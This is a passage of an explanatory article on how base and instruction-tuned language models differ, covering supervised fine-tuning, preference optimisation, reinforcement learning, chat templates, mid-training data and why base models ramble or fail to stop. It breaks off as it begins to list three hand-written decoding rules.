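# Why post-training methods behave differently on base and instruction-tuned language models

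## What is a base model, and what does post-training do to it?

Developers train a large language model in two phases. In pretraining, they train a neural network to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of documents, much of it from the web. This produces a base model, which continues any text it is given. In post-training, they train the same network further, on far less data, to answer requests. This produces an instruction-tuned model, or instruct model. The chatbots most people have used are instruct models.

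Post-training covers several methods. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses example responses, preference optimisation uses judgements about which responses are better, self-play fine-tuning uses text the model itself produces, and reinforcement learning uses scores. The methods other than SFT often give different results on a base model than on a model that has already had SFT. Most developers run SFT first. There are good reasons to do so, though the practice may persist partly because the first systems that worked used it.

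### Predicting the next token

*Lecture 1* of Lambert's course on post-training introduces a language model as a model that assigns probabilities to text. It handles text as tokens, which are words or chunks of words. Given the tokens so far, the model outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A program picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

The options at each step include an end token, which stops generation and, in pretraining data, marks the end of a document. Cheng, Tian and Xu (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance*, treat generation as a path through a branching tree. They prove that choosing among all the tokens, including the end token, is equivalent to first choosing whether to stop and then, if generation continues, choosing the next token. So every model has a tendency to stop at certain points,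 and a base model's tendency comes from where documents end.

The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each of which depends on the tokens before it. For example, the prompt "The capital of France is" might get a response of three tokens: "Paris", a full stop, and the end token. If a base model gives these tokens probabilities of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2 in turn (the numbers are invented), the response has probability 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.06. This is low mainly because the end token is unlikely, since a page that mentions Paris usually continues. It has little to do with doubt about the capital.

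Products like this shrink quickly as responses get longer. If each token has a probability of 0.8, a 300-token response has a probability of about 10⁻²⁹. Researchers therefore work with the log-probability, the natural logarithm of the probability, which turns the product into a sum. In the example, the log-probability is ln 0.6 + ln 0.5 + ln 0.2 = −0.51 − 0.69 − 1.61 = −2.81. Log-probabilities are never positive, and values closer to zero mean more probable responses.

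### One request, two models

In January 2022 OpenAI announced InstructGPT, a post-trained version of its base model GPT-3. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) attributed GPT-3's problems to its training, which had taught it only to predict the next word of Internet text. To illustrate, OpenAI asked both models to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences. GPT-3 responded with "Explain the theory of gravity to a 6 year old" and three similar requests, about relativity, the big bang and evolution. InstructGPT gave an explanation that began "People went to the moon, and they took pictures of what they saw".

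GPT-3's output is a reasonable continuation of the prompt, even though it looks broken. On the web, a sentence like that request stands by itself in worksheets, lists of essay titles and pages of writing exercises, where the next line is another item. Replies to such a request also exist, on forums for instance, but a username, date or greeting usually comes before the reply, and the prompt contained none of these. Jan Leike, who then headed alignment research at OpenAI, gave much the same explanation in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022): "It's trying to guess a pattern if this was text on a random webpage."

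Base models commonly follow a question with more questions, and textbooks use this as the standard example. In the RLHF Book's *Instruction Fine-Tuning* chapter, a base model given the question "What is the capital of France?" might go on to ask for the capitals of Germany and Italy. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) attributes this to lists of questions in the training data. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023) lists four typical behaviours of untuned models: asking extra questions, repeating the question, adding context around it, and answering it badly.

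A user can often get an answer from a base model by writing the opening of a document in which the answer would come next. To get an essay, for example, the user would introduce it as if it already existed instead of asking for it. In 2022, OpenAI interpreted post-training as a process that "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had, and noted that the procedure used less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining. That percentage doesn't prove the interpretation, because a small amount of training could still teach the model something new. But if the interpretation is roughly right, what the later methods can achieve depends heavily on what the starting model already does, and how often.

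### Supervised fine-tuning

SFT is the simplest way to change that. The data are prompts with responses that somebody considers good, and the training raises the probability of each response given its prompt. Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, define the loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible, as an average over the *n* examples:

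$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \bigl(-\log p_\theta(y_j \mid x_j)\bigr)$$

Here *x*ⱼ is a prompt, *y*ⱼ is its response, and θ stands for the network's adjustable parameters. Each term is the negative log-probability of a response, which is a sum over tokens. For the Paris example the loss starts at 2.81. If training raises the three probabilities to 0.95, 0.95 and 0.9, the response has probability 0.81 and the loss falls to 0.21. More than half of that improvement comes from the end token. Developers put one at the end of every training response, so SFT teaches a model when to stop as well as what to write.

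The RLHF Book stresses that SFT uses the same loss as pretraining. The data and the tokens that count toward the loss are different. Pretraining scores the model on every token of a document. In SFT, developers usually mask the prompt, leaving its tokens out of the loss, so the model isn't trained to write users' questions.

They also put each conversation into a chat template, a fixed set of markers around the turns. One marker opens the user's turn, another closes it, and a third opens the assistant's turn. The model generates from there until it produces the end token. Ordinary words would make poor markers because they can also appear inside a message. If a user asked how people use the string "User:" in model training, the prompt would contain two places where a turn seems to begin. The meaning of the markers seems to matter much less. When Hewitt and colleagues replaced tags that named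 the user and the assistant with the arbitrary letters A and B, their conclusions stayed the same.

However, the loss measures how closely the model imitates particular responses, which is only a stand-in for the response quality developers want. When OpenAI's researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 for InstructGPT, the loss on held-out examples began to rise after one pass through the data. They trained for 16 passes anyway, because human ratings of the responses kept improving. The remaining methods optimize for quality more directly.

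### Preferences, self-play and rewards

Preference optimisation usually trains on pairs of responses to the same prompt, with the better one labelled, though some variants use single responses labelled good or bad. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known method, DPO. Its loss falls as the better response gains log-probability relative to the worse one. DPO does not sample from the model during training.

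Self-play fine-tuning samples from the model and trains on the results. One version starts from ordinary SFT data and pushes the model towards the human response and away from the response an earlier copy gave to the same prompt. In other versions, the model also writes the problems, and developers supply only a way to check the answers.

Reinforcement learning needs prompts and a source of scores, but no example responses. The model generates a response, a scorer rates it as a whole, and the update makes high-scoring responses more probable. The scorer may be a program that checks whether the answer to a math problem is correct, or a reward model, which is a second network that predicts which responses people would prefer.

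Researchers call responses on-policy data if the model being trained wrote them, and off-policy data if they came from a person or another model. ("Policy" is the reinforcement-learning term for whatever is acting, which here is the model.) Reinforcement learning mostly uses on-policy data, while SFT mostly uses off-policy data. DPO can be close to either. In Rafailov and colleagues' procedure, the pairs come from the model's own starting version, so they are on-policy at the start of training, but in practice people often reuse public datasets of other models' responses. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, lists the use of such off-policy data among the main suspected reasons why DPO and similar algorithms tend to perform slightly worse than reinforcement learning. He adds that the choice among these algorithms matters far less than the initial model and the data.

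The initial model also has a formal place in the mathematics. Methods of this kind usually keep a reference model, a frozen copy of the model as it was at the start of the stage, and they discourage the trained model from moving far away from it. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, maximises the reward minus a penalty. The penalty is a coefficient β times the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution lies from another:

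$$\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\right]$$

Here π is the trained model, π_ref the reference model, *x* the prompt and *y* a response sampled from the trained model. The divergence is the average amount by which the trained model's log-probability for its own responses exceeds the reference model's. It is zero if the two models agree exactly. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. A reward model is accurate only for responses like those it was trained on, and without a constraint the trained model can collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

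The choice of reference model can greatly change the divergence penalty. Suppose a prompt allows only two outcomes, an answer or a further question, and the aim is a model that answers 90% of the time. If the reference model answers half the time, the divergence is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. If it answers 1% of the time, as a base model might, the divergence is about 3.8, so the penalty is about ten times as large for the same final behaviour. Real prompts allow far more than two responses, so these particular numbers mean little, but the direction of the effect is the same.

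### The usual order

InstructGPT made it standard to follow pretraining with SFT and then preference or reinforcement stages. The InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), applied this sequence to requests of every kind. The paper credits the sequence to Ziegler and colleagues (2019) and Stiennon and colleagues (2020), who had used it for continuing text in a given style and for summarising.

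To train InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write good responses to prompts, and fine-tuned GPT-3 on a dataset of about 13,000 prompts with these responses. The contractors then ranked between four and nine responses to each of 33,000 prompts, and OpenAI trained a reward model on the rankings. Finally, OpenAI trained the fine-tuned model on 31,000 prompts with PPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm, and applied a KL penalty at every token.

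This design uses the SFT model in four ways. The SFT model generated most of the responses that the contractors ranked. The reward model began as an SFT model with its last layer removed, reinforcement learning started from the SFT model, and the KL penalty measured distance from it. Dropping the SFT stage therefore requires a substitute for each use.

Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 had worked examples in its prompt. The model trained with SFT alone ranked between prompted GPT-3 and InstructGPT. However, it made up facts less often than InstructGPT in tasks where the response should use only information in the prompt. OpenAI reported made-up facts in 41% of GPT-3's outputs, 17% of InstructGPT's and 8% of the SFT model's. The baselines did not include GPT-3 trained with reinforcement learning but no SFT,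 so the experiment showed that SFT followed by reinforcement learning works, but not whether the SFT is necessary.

Later methods kept this sequence. Rafailov and colleagues use an SFT model as DPO's reference model when one is available. Otherwise, they first train a model on the preferred responses in the dataset, which in effect produces one. Tülu 3, an open recipe from 2024 and one of those Lambert collects, uses about a million SFT examples, then about a million preference pairs, then reinforcement learning on some 10,000 prompts with checkable answers. Several recipes from 2026 are more elaborate but still begin with SFT. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash, for example, goes from general SFT to a set of specialist models, each trained with more SFT and a lot of reinforcement learning, and then merges their skills into a single model.

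Training for DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model that did the most to draw attention to reinforcement learning, also began with SFT, on more than 100,000 samples of reasoning. But those samples came from R1-Zero, which DeepSeek had trained by reinforcement learning directly from a base model.

The RLHF Book argues that most of the later pipeline cannot run unless the model already has some basic ability to follow instructions. R1-Zero is hard to reconcile with that view, at least in mathematics and code. The formulas don't explain why SFT comes first either, since the DPO loss and the reinforcement-learning objective can both be applied to any language model. Perhaps a base model produces too few good responses for the later methods to work with, or perhaps SFT is just a more efficient way to get a result that those methods would eventually reach without it. The two explanations predict different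 outcomes when SFT is skipped.

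## How does instruction data differ from pretraining text, and how much of it do base models already contain?

The less SFT data resemble what a base model has already trained on, the more SFT has to change the model. For GPT-3, it was fair to say that pretraining used web pages, SFT used conversations, and the two had little in common. Developers have since added large amounts of question-answer and instruction data to pretraining, so the difference now varies widely between base models.

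### The same advice in two formats

A pretraining sequence might contain the end of a gardening article ("...and angle the cut so that water runs off. Filed under: Roses"), an end-of-document token, a short Python program, another end-of-document token, and the first pages of a court ruling. Nearly every token counts toward the loss.

An SFT example on the same subject would start with a marker that opens the user's turn. Then come the words "How do I prune a rose?", a marker that closes the turn, a marker that opens the assistant's turn, the words "Cut just above an outward-facing bud, at a slight angle", and the end token. Only the answer and the end token count toward the loss. (Both examples are invented.)

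The model learns from the first sequence that pruning advice tends to come late in an article about roses, and from the second that such advice follows a request for it. The web also contains answered requests, but in SFT data an answer always follows the assistant's marker.

Masking the prompt can leave very few tokens that count toward the loss. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) describe an extreme case in *Apertus v1.5 Technical Report*, which covers a family of open models from ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss supercomputing centre CSCS. To train the model on long inputs, they inserted questions into documents and masked the documents. They estimate that about 0.3% of the tokens in this data counted toward the loss for sequences of 32,768 tokens, and about 0.05% for sequences of 262,144. In ordinary pretraining, they also leave a random subset of positions out of the loss so that the model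 doesn't memorise passages word for word.

Packing several documents into one sequence creates another difference. Unless the developer prevents it, the model can use the Python program as context when it predicts the court ruling. Xu and colleagues prevent this with an attention mask that lets each token attend only to its own document. SFT is simplest with one conversation per sequence, but many developers pack conversations too, to save compute, so this difference is often small.

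### Tokens the model has never seen

The template markers can cause more trouble. A model represents each token by a vector of numbers, called its embedding, and learns that vector from the text where the token appears. If a marker never appears in pretraining, its embedding stays close to its arbitrary starting value. For instance, Apertus 1.5 encloses the results of software tools in two markers that Apertus 1.0 had only reserved in its vocabulary. When Xu and colleagues added tokens for images and audio, the new embeddings started at roughly a tenth the size of the trained text embeddings.

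The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) ran into this problem while building its open model Olmo 3. The researchers continued pretraining on a mix of web text and SFT conversations, with and without a chat template (*Olmo 3*, 2025). On GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school math word problems, the model scored 49.43 without the template and 0 with it. When the researchers kept the template but wrote its markers in ordinary text instead of new tokens, the model scored 46.02, so the new tokens, not the layout, caused the score of 0.

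The model could still do arithmetic, but it kept producing the markers in its output, and the scoring program mostly failed to extract its answers. Ai2 dropped the template from this phase and separated messages with blank lines instead. Anyone who puts a base model's prompt into an unfamiliar chat template probably faces a similar problem, since a poor score may reflect the markers as much as the task.

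### A narrower range of text

SFT data usually cover fewer tasks and tones than the web does. Many SFT datasets consist of responses from a few chat models, so they share those models' stylistic patterns, such as a friendly opening, a numbered list and a closing reminder.

Instruction data also differs from pretraining text in length, though it is no longer always shorter. In the pool from which Ai2 drew Olmo 3's later pretraining data, dividing tokens by documents gives an average of about 300 tokens for an example from FLAN (a collection of older language tasks rewritten as instructions), 830 for an SFT conversation, 1,400 for a web page and 8,400 for a scientific PDF. But the pool also contains reasoning traces, in which a model works through a problem at length, and one set of these averages about 10,900 tokens. SFT on reasoning traces therefore trains a base model to produce much longer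 unbroken text than most web pages contain.

### Measuring the gap token by token

The most direct measure of the gap between instruction data and pretraining text is the probability the base model assigns to SFT responses before any SFT, which sets the initial SFT loss. However, a low probability doesn't necessarily mean the format is unfamiliar.

Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2025), in *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions*, pretrained models of up to a billion parameters on web text and fine-tuned them on several datasets. After SFT, the largest had a loss of 0.94 on held-out GSM8K solutions and 3.32 on responses from LIMA, a set of 1,000 carefully chosen requests and answers. If these are averages per token, the typical token probabilities are about 39% and 4%. The model had already trained on both formats when these losses were measured. LIMA's responses are probably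 harder to predict because an open question has many good answers, while a simple math problem can be worked out in only a few ways.

*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* avoids this difficulty by comparing two models on the same text. The researchers gave 1,000 requests to the chat version of Llama 2 and recorded its responses, always taking the most probable token. At every position, they then gave the base version the request and the response so far, and checked how highly it ranked the chat model's next token.

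The base model ranked the chat model's token first at 77.7% of positions, which the paper calls unshifted, and in the top three at 92.2%. The paper calls positions shifted when the token ranked below third. These averages imply a shifted share of 7.8%, slightly more than the 5–7% the paper gives for three pairs of 7-billion-parameter models. The shifted tokens were often words such as "However", "cannot" and "Here". In a response about the smallest dog breed, "Chihuahua" and the dog's weight were mostly at unshifted positions. The two models differed most at the start of a response and less as it went on.

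The researchers took this as evidence for the superficial alignment hypothesis, according to which a model gains almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and alignment mainly teaches it which format to use. Zhou and colleagues proposed the hypothesis in 2023, after they fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model on LIMA alone and got a good assistant.

The researchers also tested base models with URIAL, a prompt they wrote that contains general instructions and three example answers in the style of a chat assistant. They had OpenAI's models score the responses from 1 to 5. The base model Mistral-7B averaged 4.63 with URIAL, while its official instruct version averaged 4.44. The base model Llama-2-7B averaged 2.90 with a simple template and 4.33 with URIAL, while its chat version averaged 4.47.

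The URIAL scores show that a thousand tokens of context can replace much of what SFT does for ordinary requests. The token percentages are weaker evidence than they seem, because the base model always starts from the chat model's words. They show how it continues a good answer, not whether it would begin one. If agreement at each position were independent, a base model that agrees with the chat model 77.7% of the time would match only three or four tokens on average before diverging. Since the differences cluster at the start, it would often diverge sooner, and it would then be continuing a different text.

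Ranks also don't show how probable a token is. A token can rank first in both models but have a probability of 0.3 in one and 0.99 in the other, which matters when a program samples tokens instead of always taking the top one. The count also gives every token equal weight, even though a few can determine most of a response's meaning. For example, whether a response opens with "Here" or "I cannot" largely determines what follows.

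Later work suggests that the hypothesis is about right for style but wrong for some abilities. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) found that style and format stopped improving much after about 100 examples, while reasoning kept improving with more data. It also warns that a language model used as a judge can rate chatbot-style answers to math questions higher even when they come from a model that is bad at math, which is a reason to be careful with the URIAL scores. The URIAL researchers accept that coding, mathematics and agent tasks may still need training.

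*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) tried to isolate the superficial part of alignment and add only that to a base model. This reproduced much of alignment's effect, especially on safety and toxicity, but not all of it.

### Choosing responses that fit the base model

If SFT works by building on what a base model already does, then responses that are fairly probable under that model should make better training data. Zhang, Dai and Peng (2025), in *The Best Instruction-Tuning Data are Those That Fit*, tested this with a method called GRAPE (unrelated to the GRAPE in the title of the reinforcement-learning paper mentioned earlier). The method collects several responses to each prompt, computes the probability of each under the base model, and keeps the most probable for ordinary SFT. Since the prompts stay the same, the selection doesn't simply favour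 easy questions.

In the controlled experiment, Zhang and colleagues used about 80,800 prompts in code, math and logic. They collected about ten extra responses per prompt from six instruct models and filtered them by their answers. Then they trained four base models on the GRAPE selection and on three alternatives: the dataset's original responses, responses from the strongest of the six models (Llama-3.1-405B), and three times as many responses chosen at random. The table gives average scores on code and math benchmarks.

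| Base model | Original responses | Strongest model's responses | Three times the data | GRAPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 32.7 | 32.7 | 32.7 | 36.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.8 | 38.8 | 31.7 | 41.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 20.3 | 18.9 | 19.0 | 24.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 45.1 | 42.9 | 39.4 | 56.7 |

GRAPE scored highest in every row, with the same number of examples or fewer. Qwen's gain over the original responses may be unreliable, because two of the nine scores behind the 45.1 are identical to scores for Llama-3.2-3B, which looks like a copying error. But the pattern holds without that row. For three of the four base models, training on the strongest model's responses worked no better than training on the original ones, so a response that is good in general isn't necessarily good for training a particular model.

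Zhang and colleagues then applied the method to public SFT and preference data from Tülu 3 and OLMo 2, without generating anything new. They found about 350,000 prompts with at least two responses. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 35.9 after training on the GRAPE selection, against 32.8 after training on randomly chosen responses to the same prompts. Tülu 3's own SFT model, trained on 939,000 examples, averaged 32.4. Training on the least probable responses seems to have given 30.8, although the results table labels that row "Highest". The gain of about three points over random choice is the most informative result, because the prompts and the number of examples are the same.

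Zhang and colleagues tried training on responses from a fine-tuned copy of the same base model, which are close to the model's own and so should fit it well. This did worse than the original data, averaging 28.4 against 32.7 for Mistral-7B and 29.4 against 36.8 for Llama-3.1-8B. They attribute the drop to a loss of variety in the responses. Selecting responses by fit seems to help when the candidates are good and come from varied sources, but it can't replace those sources.

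### Instruction data inside base models

GRAPE adjusts the SFT data to suit the base model, but developers now also use mid-training to prepare the base model for the SFT data. Liu and colleagues define mid-training as a phase between pretraining and post-training that mixes general text with more specialised data, often code, math and instructions. The model still trains by predicting the next token, and developers usually call the result a base model.

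*Olmo 3* gives an unusually full account of one such phase, which used 100 billion tokens. Adding up its sources by type gives the following mix:

| Type of data | Billions of tokens |
|---|---|
| Web pages and PDFs | 32.4 |
| Code | 20.0 |
| Synthetic math | 19.2 |
| Synthetic questions and answers | 13.9 |
| Reasoning traces | 8.3 |
| Instructions with responses | 6.1 |

The last three rows make up more than a quarter of the total. The actual share of text in question-answer form is higher, because some of the synthetic math also consists of problems with solutions. The instruction row includes 1.45 million documents from an expanded version of Tülu 3's SFT data, so Olmo 3's base model had already trained on more Tülu 3 examples than were used to train Tülu 3's SFT model.

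Other developers do similar things, but the amounts are harder to compare. Alibaba's Qwen team pretrained Qwen3 on 36 trillion tokens, including trillions generated by earlier Qwen models. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) lists textbooks and code among the generated data as well as question-answer and instruction data, so the share that resembles SFT data is unclear.

*Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes how NVIDIA had a Qwen3 reasoning model write graduate-level questions from scientific documents and then answer them without the documents. NVIDIA joined each question, reasoning trace and answer into a single text for training its own model. Training on such text is close to SFT without the template, because each request is followed directly by an instruct model's answer.

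*Apertus* (2025) reports that the last tenth of the model's 15 trillion pretraining tokens included instruction and task data, with a subset of FLAN among them. For Apertus 1.5, Xu and colleagues included about 3 billion instruction-formatted tokens in a final pretraining phase of 403 billion tokens, or 0.7%. Part of this instruction data came from the data they later used for SFT, and they computed the loss on these examples only over the assistant's tokens, as in SFT.

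Developers include this data because it improves the base model. When Ai2 left out the instruction data and reasoning traces but kept the total number of tokens the same, the base model's average score fell from 50.7 to 48.8, and its math score from 48.7 to 43.1. Xu and colleagues also saw better math, code and instruction-following after they added their small share. Repeating the data five times raised benchmark scores further but made safety behaviour worse, because the model overfitted to the few examples of refusals.

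### What a base model without assistant text looks like

A recent base model's training data will include chat assistant output even if its developers don't deliberately add instruction data in mid-training. People have posted ChatGPT's output on the web since its release in November 2022, and one of Olmo 3's web collections dates from September 2024 to June 2025. The cleanest comparison would be with a modern, full-sized model pretrained only on text from before 2022.

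Liu and colleagues pretrained small models on C4, a web dataset published in 2020, so the models trained on C4 alone can't have learned from ChatGPT's output. They also trained versions in which FLAN made up 5% of the later training data. The largest model's loss after SFT on LIMA was 3.316 with or without FLAN. By contrast, mixing in code reduced the loss after SFT on a code dataset from 2.174 to 1.888, and mixing in math reduced the loss after SFT on GSM8K from 0.942 to 0.851. The mixes that helped most had word frequencies closest to those of the SFT data.

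On this evidence, instruction data in pretraining adds little after SFT. This is hard to reconcile with the gains at Ai2 and Apertus, but the experiments differ. Liu and colleagues' models are tiny by current standards, FLAN's short academic tasks don't much resemble LIMA's open questions, and loss predicts behaviour poorly. The timing of the measurement may matter most. SFT teaches the format of a response quickly, so it could erase an earlier advantage. Someone who plans to skip SFT needs to know how large that advantage is, which has to be measured before SFT.

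"Base" therefore covers a wide range of models, from Liu and colleagues' C4 models to Olmo 3, so a claim about how little SFT a model needs may not hold for every base model. *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026), for example, concludes that minimal SFT is enough to teach the form of a response, and that reinforcement learning can then improve the reasoning. Its base model was OLMo-2-1B. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) documents that the mid-training data for that model family came from a collection with 17 billion tokens of FLAN and another 10.7 billion of math data. A model trained on such data may need less SFT than one trained only on web pages.

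Differences in pretraining data are also one suspected reason why Qwen and Llama base models respond so differently to reinforcement learning. Ai2 says it added reasoning traces to mid-training partly to prepare for Olmo 3 RL-Zero, a set of models trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model. These models skip SFT, but they have already trained on billions of tokens of the kind of data SFT would have used.

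## Why do base models repeat the prompt, ramble or fail to stop?

GPT-3 responded to the moon-landing request with a list of similar requests. Base models can also fail on a plain prompt by copying it, by answering correctly and then continuing to write, or by repeating one phrase until they reach the length limit. These failures have different causes, and some are surprisingly easy to fix.

### What the failures look like

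Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Instruct*, tested GPT-3 on 119 language tasks, giving it a definition of each task but no worked examples. They found that it usually wrote irrelevant, repetitive text and didn't stop when it should have. They also graded responses to 252 everyday requests on a four-level scale. Their example of the second-lowest level was GPT-3 giving a valid answer and then adding irrelevant text.

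*Triplets Better Than Pairs* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) includes a sample in which a model was asked for a thank-you card to an organisation that had helped the community in a crisis. The model instead wrote ten numbered questions about the organisation, starting with its name, mission and history. From the fourth onwards, every question was about the organisation's impact on someone or something, and the tenth repeated the fifth word for word. The sample may not come from a base model, because the researchers worked with both Mistral-7B and a version of it that had already had SFT.

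*A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025) is a study of models answering bar-exam questions. Before the researchers fine-tuned it, Llama 2 answered the question in the prompt, then wrote a new question with answer options and continued until it ran out of tokens. The type of prompt made no difference, but SFT reduced the problem.

The clearest case of outright copying comes from an instruct model. *Beyond the Assistant Turn* (2026) had instruct models write the user's next message after an assistant's answer. After a worked solution to a problem about arm wrestling, Qwen3.5-27B copied the original problem character for character, and it restated the prompt this way on every GSM8K problem. Developers usually mask user turns in SFT, so an instruct model may still behave much like a base model when it writes them.

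Papers show samples of these failures more often than they count them. Cheng and colleagues let several families of models generate up to 4,000 tokens per response. At most 4.32% of base-model responses reached that limit in any setting, while the rate for fine-tuned models was 0.00% in almost all settings. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025), a study of zero RL (reinforcement learning directly from a base model), tracks the share of truncated responses, which it calls the "clip ratio", because such responses rarely help training. It reports that base models often failed to stop properly early in training.

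Post-training doesn't remove the problem entirely. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) includes a 20,003-token response from Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2, a post-trained NVIDIA model, to an apparently meaningless string of characters. After about 400 tokens, the model wrote that it should ask for clarification, but then analysed the string for another 19,500 tokens. A Qwen3.5 model in the same study wrote a suitable reply and labelled it as final, but then kept returning to the same ending.

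### The prompt as the start of a document

Like GPT-3's list, the copied prompts and extra questions continue the document that the prompt began. Wei, Bosma and colleagues at Google had to work around this when they built FLAN, an early instruction-tuned model that shares its name with the data collection (*Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, 2021). They started from LaMDA-PT, a base model with 137 billion parameters. They considered it unsuitable for plain instructions, so they measured its baseline scores with the prompts OpenAI had used for GPT-3. They suggested that models like GPT-3 do worse without examples because a bare prompt doesn't look much like pretraining text.

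Exam questions usually come in sets, so after answering one, a base model may invent another question and answer that too. Examples in the prompt help the model answer, but they can make this failure worse, because three questions with answers look even more like a list that continues.

The model could also stop at that point, but few documents end after one short answer. Some base models may hardly have learned the end token at all. According to *From Loops to Oops* (2024), pretrained models don't produce end tokens, because developers often train them on fixed-length sequences. When its researchers asked for lists of answers, they had to detect where the output left the list and changed topic. Cheng and colleagues' base models rarely ran to the limit, so the claim about end tokens is too strong in general, but it may well hold for some models.

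### How a small probability becomes a long response

Suppose the end token has the same probability *p* at every step. The chance that the model hasn't stopped after *N* tokens is then

$$(1-p)^N$$

and the average response is about 1/*p* tokens long. If *p* is 0.0005, about 36% of responses run past 2,048 tokens. If *p* is 0.005, only about 0.0035% do, or one in 29,000. Both probabilities are tiny, yet one makes endless rambling routine and the other makes it almost unheard of. This helps explain why a small amount of SFT can cure the problem.

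Values of *p* near the lower one are realistic for a base model. Web pages in Olmo 3's data pool average about 1,400 tokens, so in text like this about one token in 1,400 is an end token, and *p* averages about 0.0007. At that rate, 5.7% of responses would still be unfinished after 4,000 tokens, which is close to the highest rate Cheng and colleagues measured. The agreement is partly luck, because *p* isn't constant in a real model. It jumps where a document could plausibly end and is close to zero mid-sentence.

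The program that picks the tokens matters as well. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2020), in *Consistency of a Recurrent Language Model With Respect to Incomplete Decoding*, study non-terminating sequences, meaning infinitely long ones that never reach the end token. They call a model consistent if it gives such sequences a total probability of zero. A model meets this condition if the end token's probability always stays above some fixed value ξ, however small:

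$$P(|Y| = \infty) \le \lim_{t \to \infty} (1-\xi)^t = 0$$

Here *Y* is the generated sequence, |*Y*| is its length and *t* counts tokens. This is the same calculation as before, with an unlimited number of steps.

However, the guarantee applies only if the program samples from all the tokens, and most programs leave some out. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Top-*k* sampling considers only the *k* most probable, and nucleus sampling keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to more than a threshold. Welleck and colleagues prove that methods like these can produce endless text even from a consistent model. They construct a small network that always ranks the end token last but gives it some probability. Sampling from all the tokens therefore stops eventually, while a program that excludes just the last-ranked token at each step never stops because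 it can never choose the end token.

If a base model gives the end token a probability of 0.0005 at every step, sampling from the full distribution stops after about 2,000 tokens on average, while greedy decoding never stops because it always picks a more likely token. Truncation rates from different studies are therefore hard to compare unless the studies used the same decoding method.

The proof shows only that endless text is possible, but Welleck and colleagues also observed the problem in language models trained on Wikipedia articles. They proposed two remedies that worked in their experiments. A program can always keep the end token among the candidates for the next token, or developers can build the model so that the end token's probability rises at every step.

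### How repetition feeds itself

A low probability of stopping explains long responses but not loops, since real documents rarely repeat one sentence for pages. *Learning to Break the Loop* (2022) attributes loops to self-reinforcement. It found that in over 90% of cases, a single earlier occurrence of a sentence made the model more likely to repeat it. For example, if "I love oranges" is already in the context, the model gives "oranges" a higher probability the next time it reaches "I love". Further repetitions raise the probability more. Sentences that had a high probability from the start are the most prone to this, which may be why loops are often bland. The same loops occur when models read text from images, and *DharmaOCR* (2026), a paper on that task, credits Holtzman and colleagues with an earlier illustration of the effect.

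Once a loop has started, it also makes the end token less likely. Suppose each token of a ten-token sentence has a probability of 0.5 (the numbers are again invented). The model then repeats the whole sentence about once in 1,000 attempts. If repetition has raised each probability to 0.99, the model repeats the sentence about 90% of the time, and all other tokens, including the end token, share the remaining 1% at each step. Sampling can still leave the loop by chance, but greedy decoding stays in it unless a different token becomes the most likely one.

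Part of the mechanism behind repetition is useful in other contexts. Language models contain induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current text and copy what came after it. The survey *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that these heads are fundamental to learning from examples in a prompt, and it treats some repetition loops as an uncontrolled form of the same process. *Repetition Neurons* (2024) found that in Gemma-2B, neurons associated with repetition were concentrated in some of the same layers as the induction heads.

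The survey describes another kind of loop, which appears very early in training and doesn't need repetition in the prompt. In these loops, the network's attention collapses onto tokens that carry little information, such as line breaks.

Researchers still disagree about why networks become prone to looping. Li, Lan and colleagues (2023), in *Repetition In Repetition Out*, attribute looping to the training data. They found a strong correlation between repetition in the training text and in the output, and they reduced looping considerably by dropping attention to repeated words during training. Other researchers think the cause lies in the trained network. *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (2026) considers the question open. To establish causes, researchers have to train their own models, so their experiments cover only a few models and usually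 one training recipe.

### Three rules instead of fine-tuning

If base models fail mainly because they stop too late, repeat themselves and use a few wrong words, then correcting those tendencies directly should be enough to get answers out of them. Hewitt and colleagues tried this with Llama-2-7B. They left the network as it was and adjusted its output probabilities at every step:

$$p(w \mid x) \propto p_{\text{base}}(w \mid x)\, e^{\,r(w,\,x)}$$

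Here *x* is the text so far, *w* is a candidate for the next token, and *r* is a score from hand-written rules. The symbol ∝ means that the results are rescaled to add up to 1. A score of 1 multiplies a token's weight by about 2.7, and a score of −5 divides it by about 150. The researchers wrote three rules:

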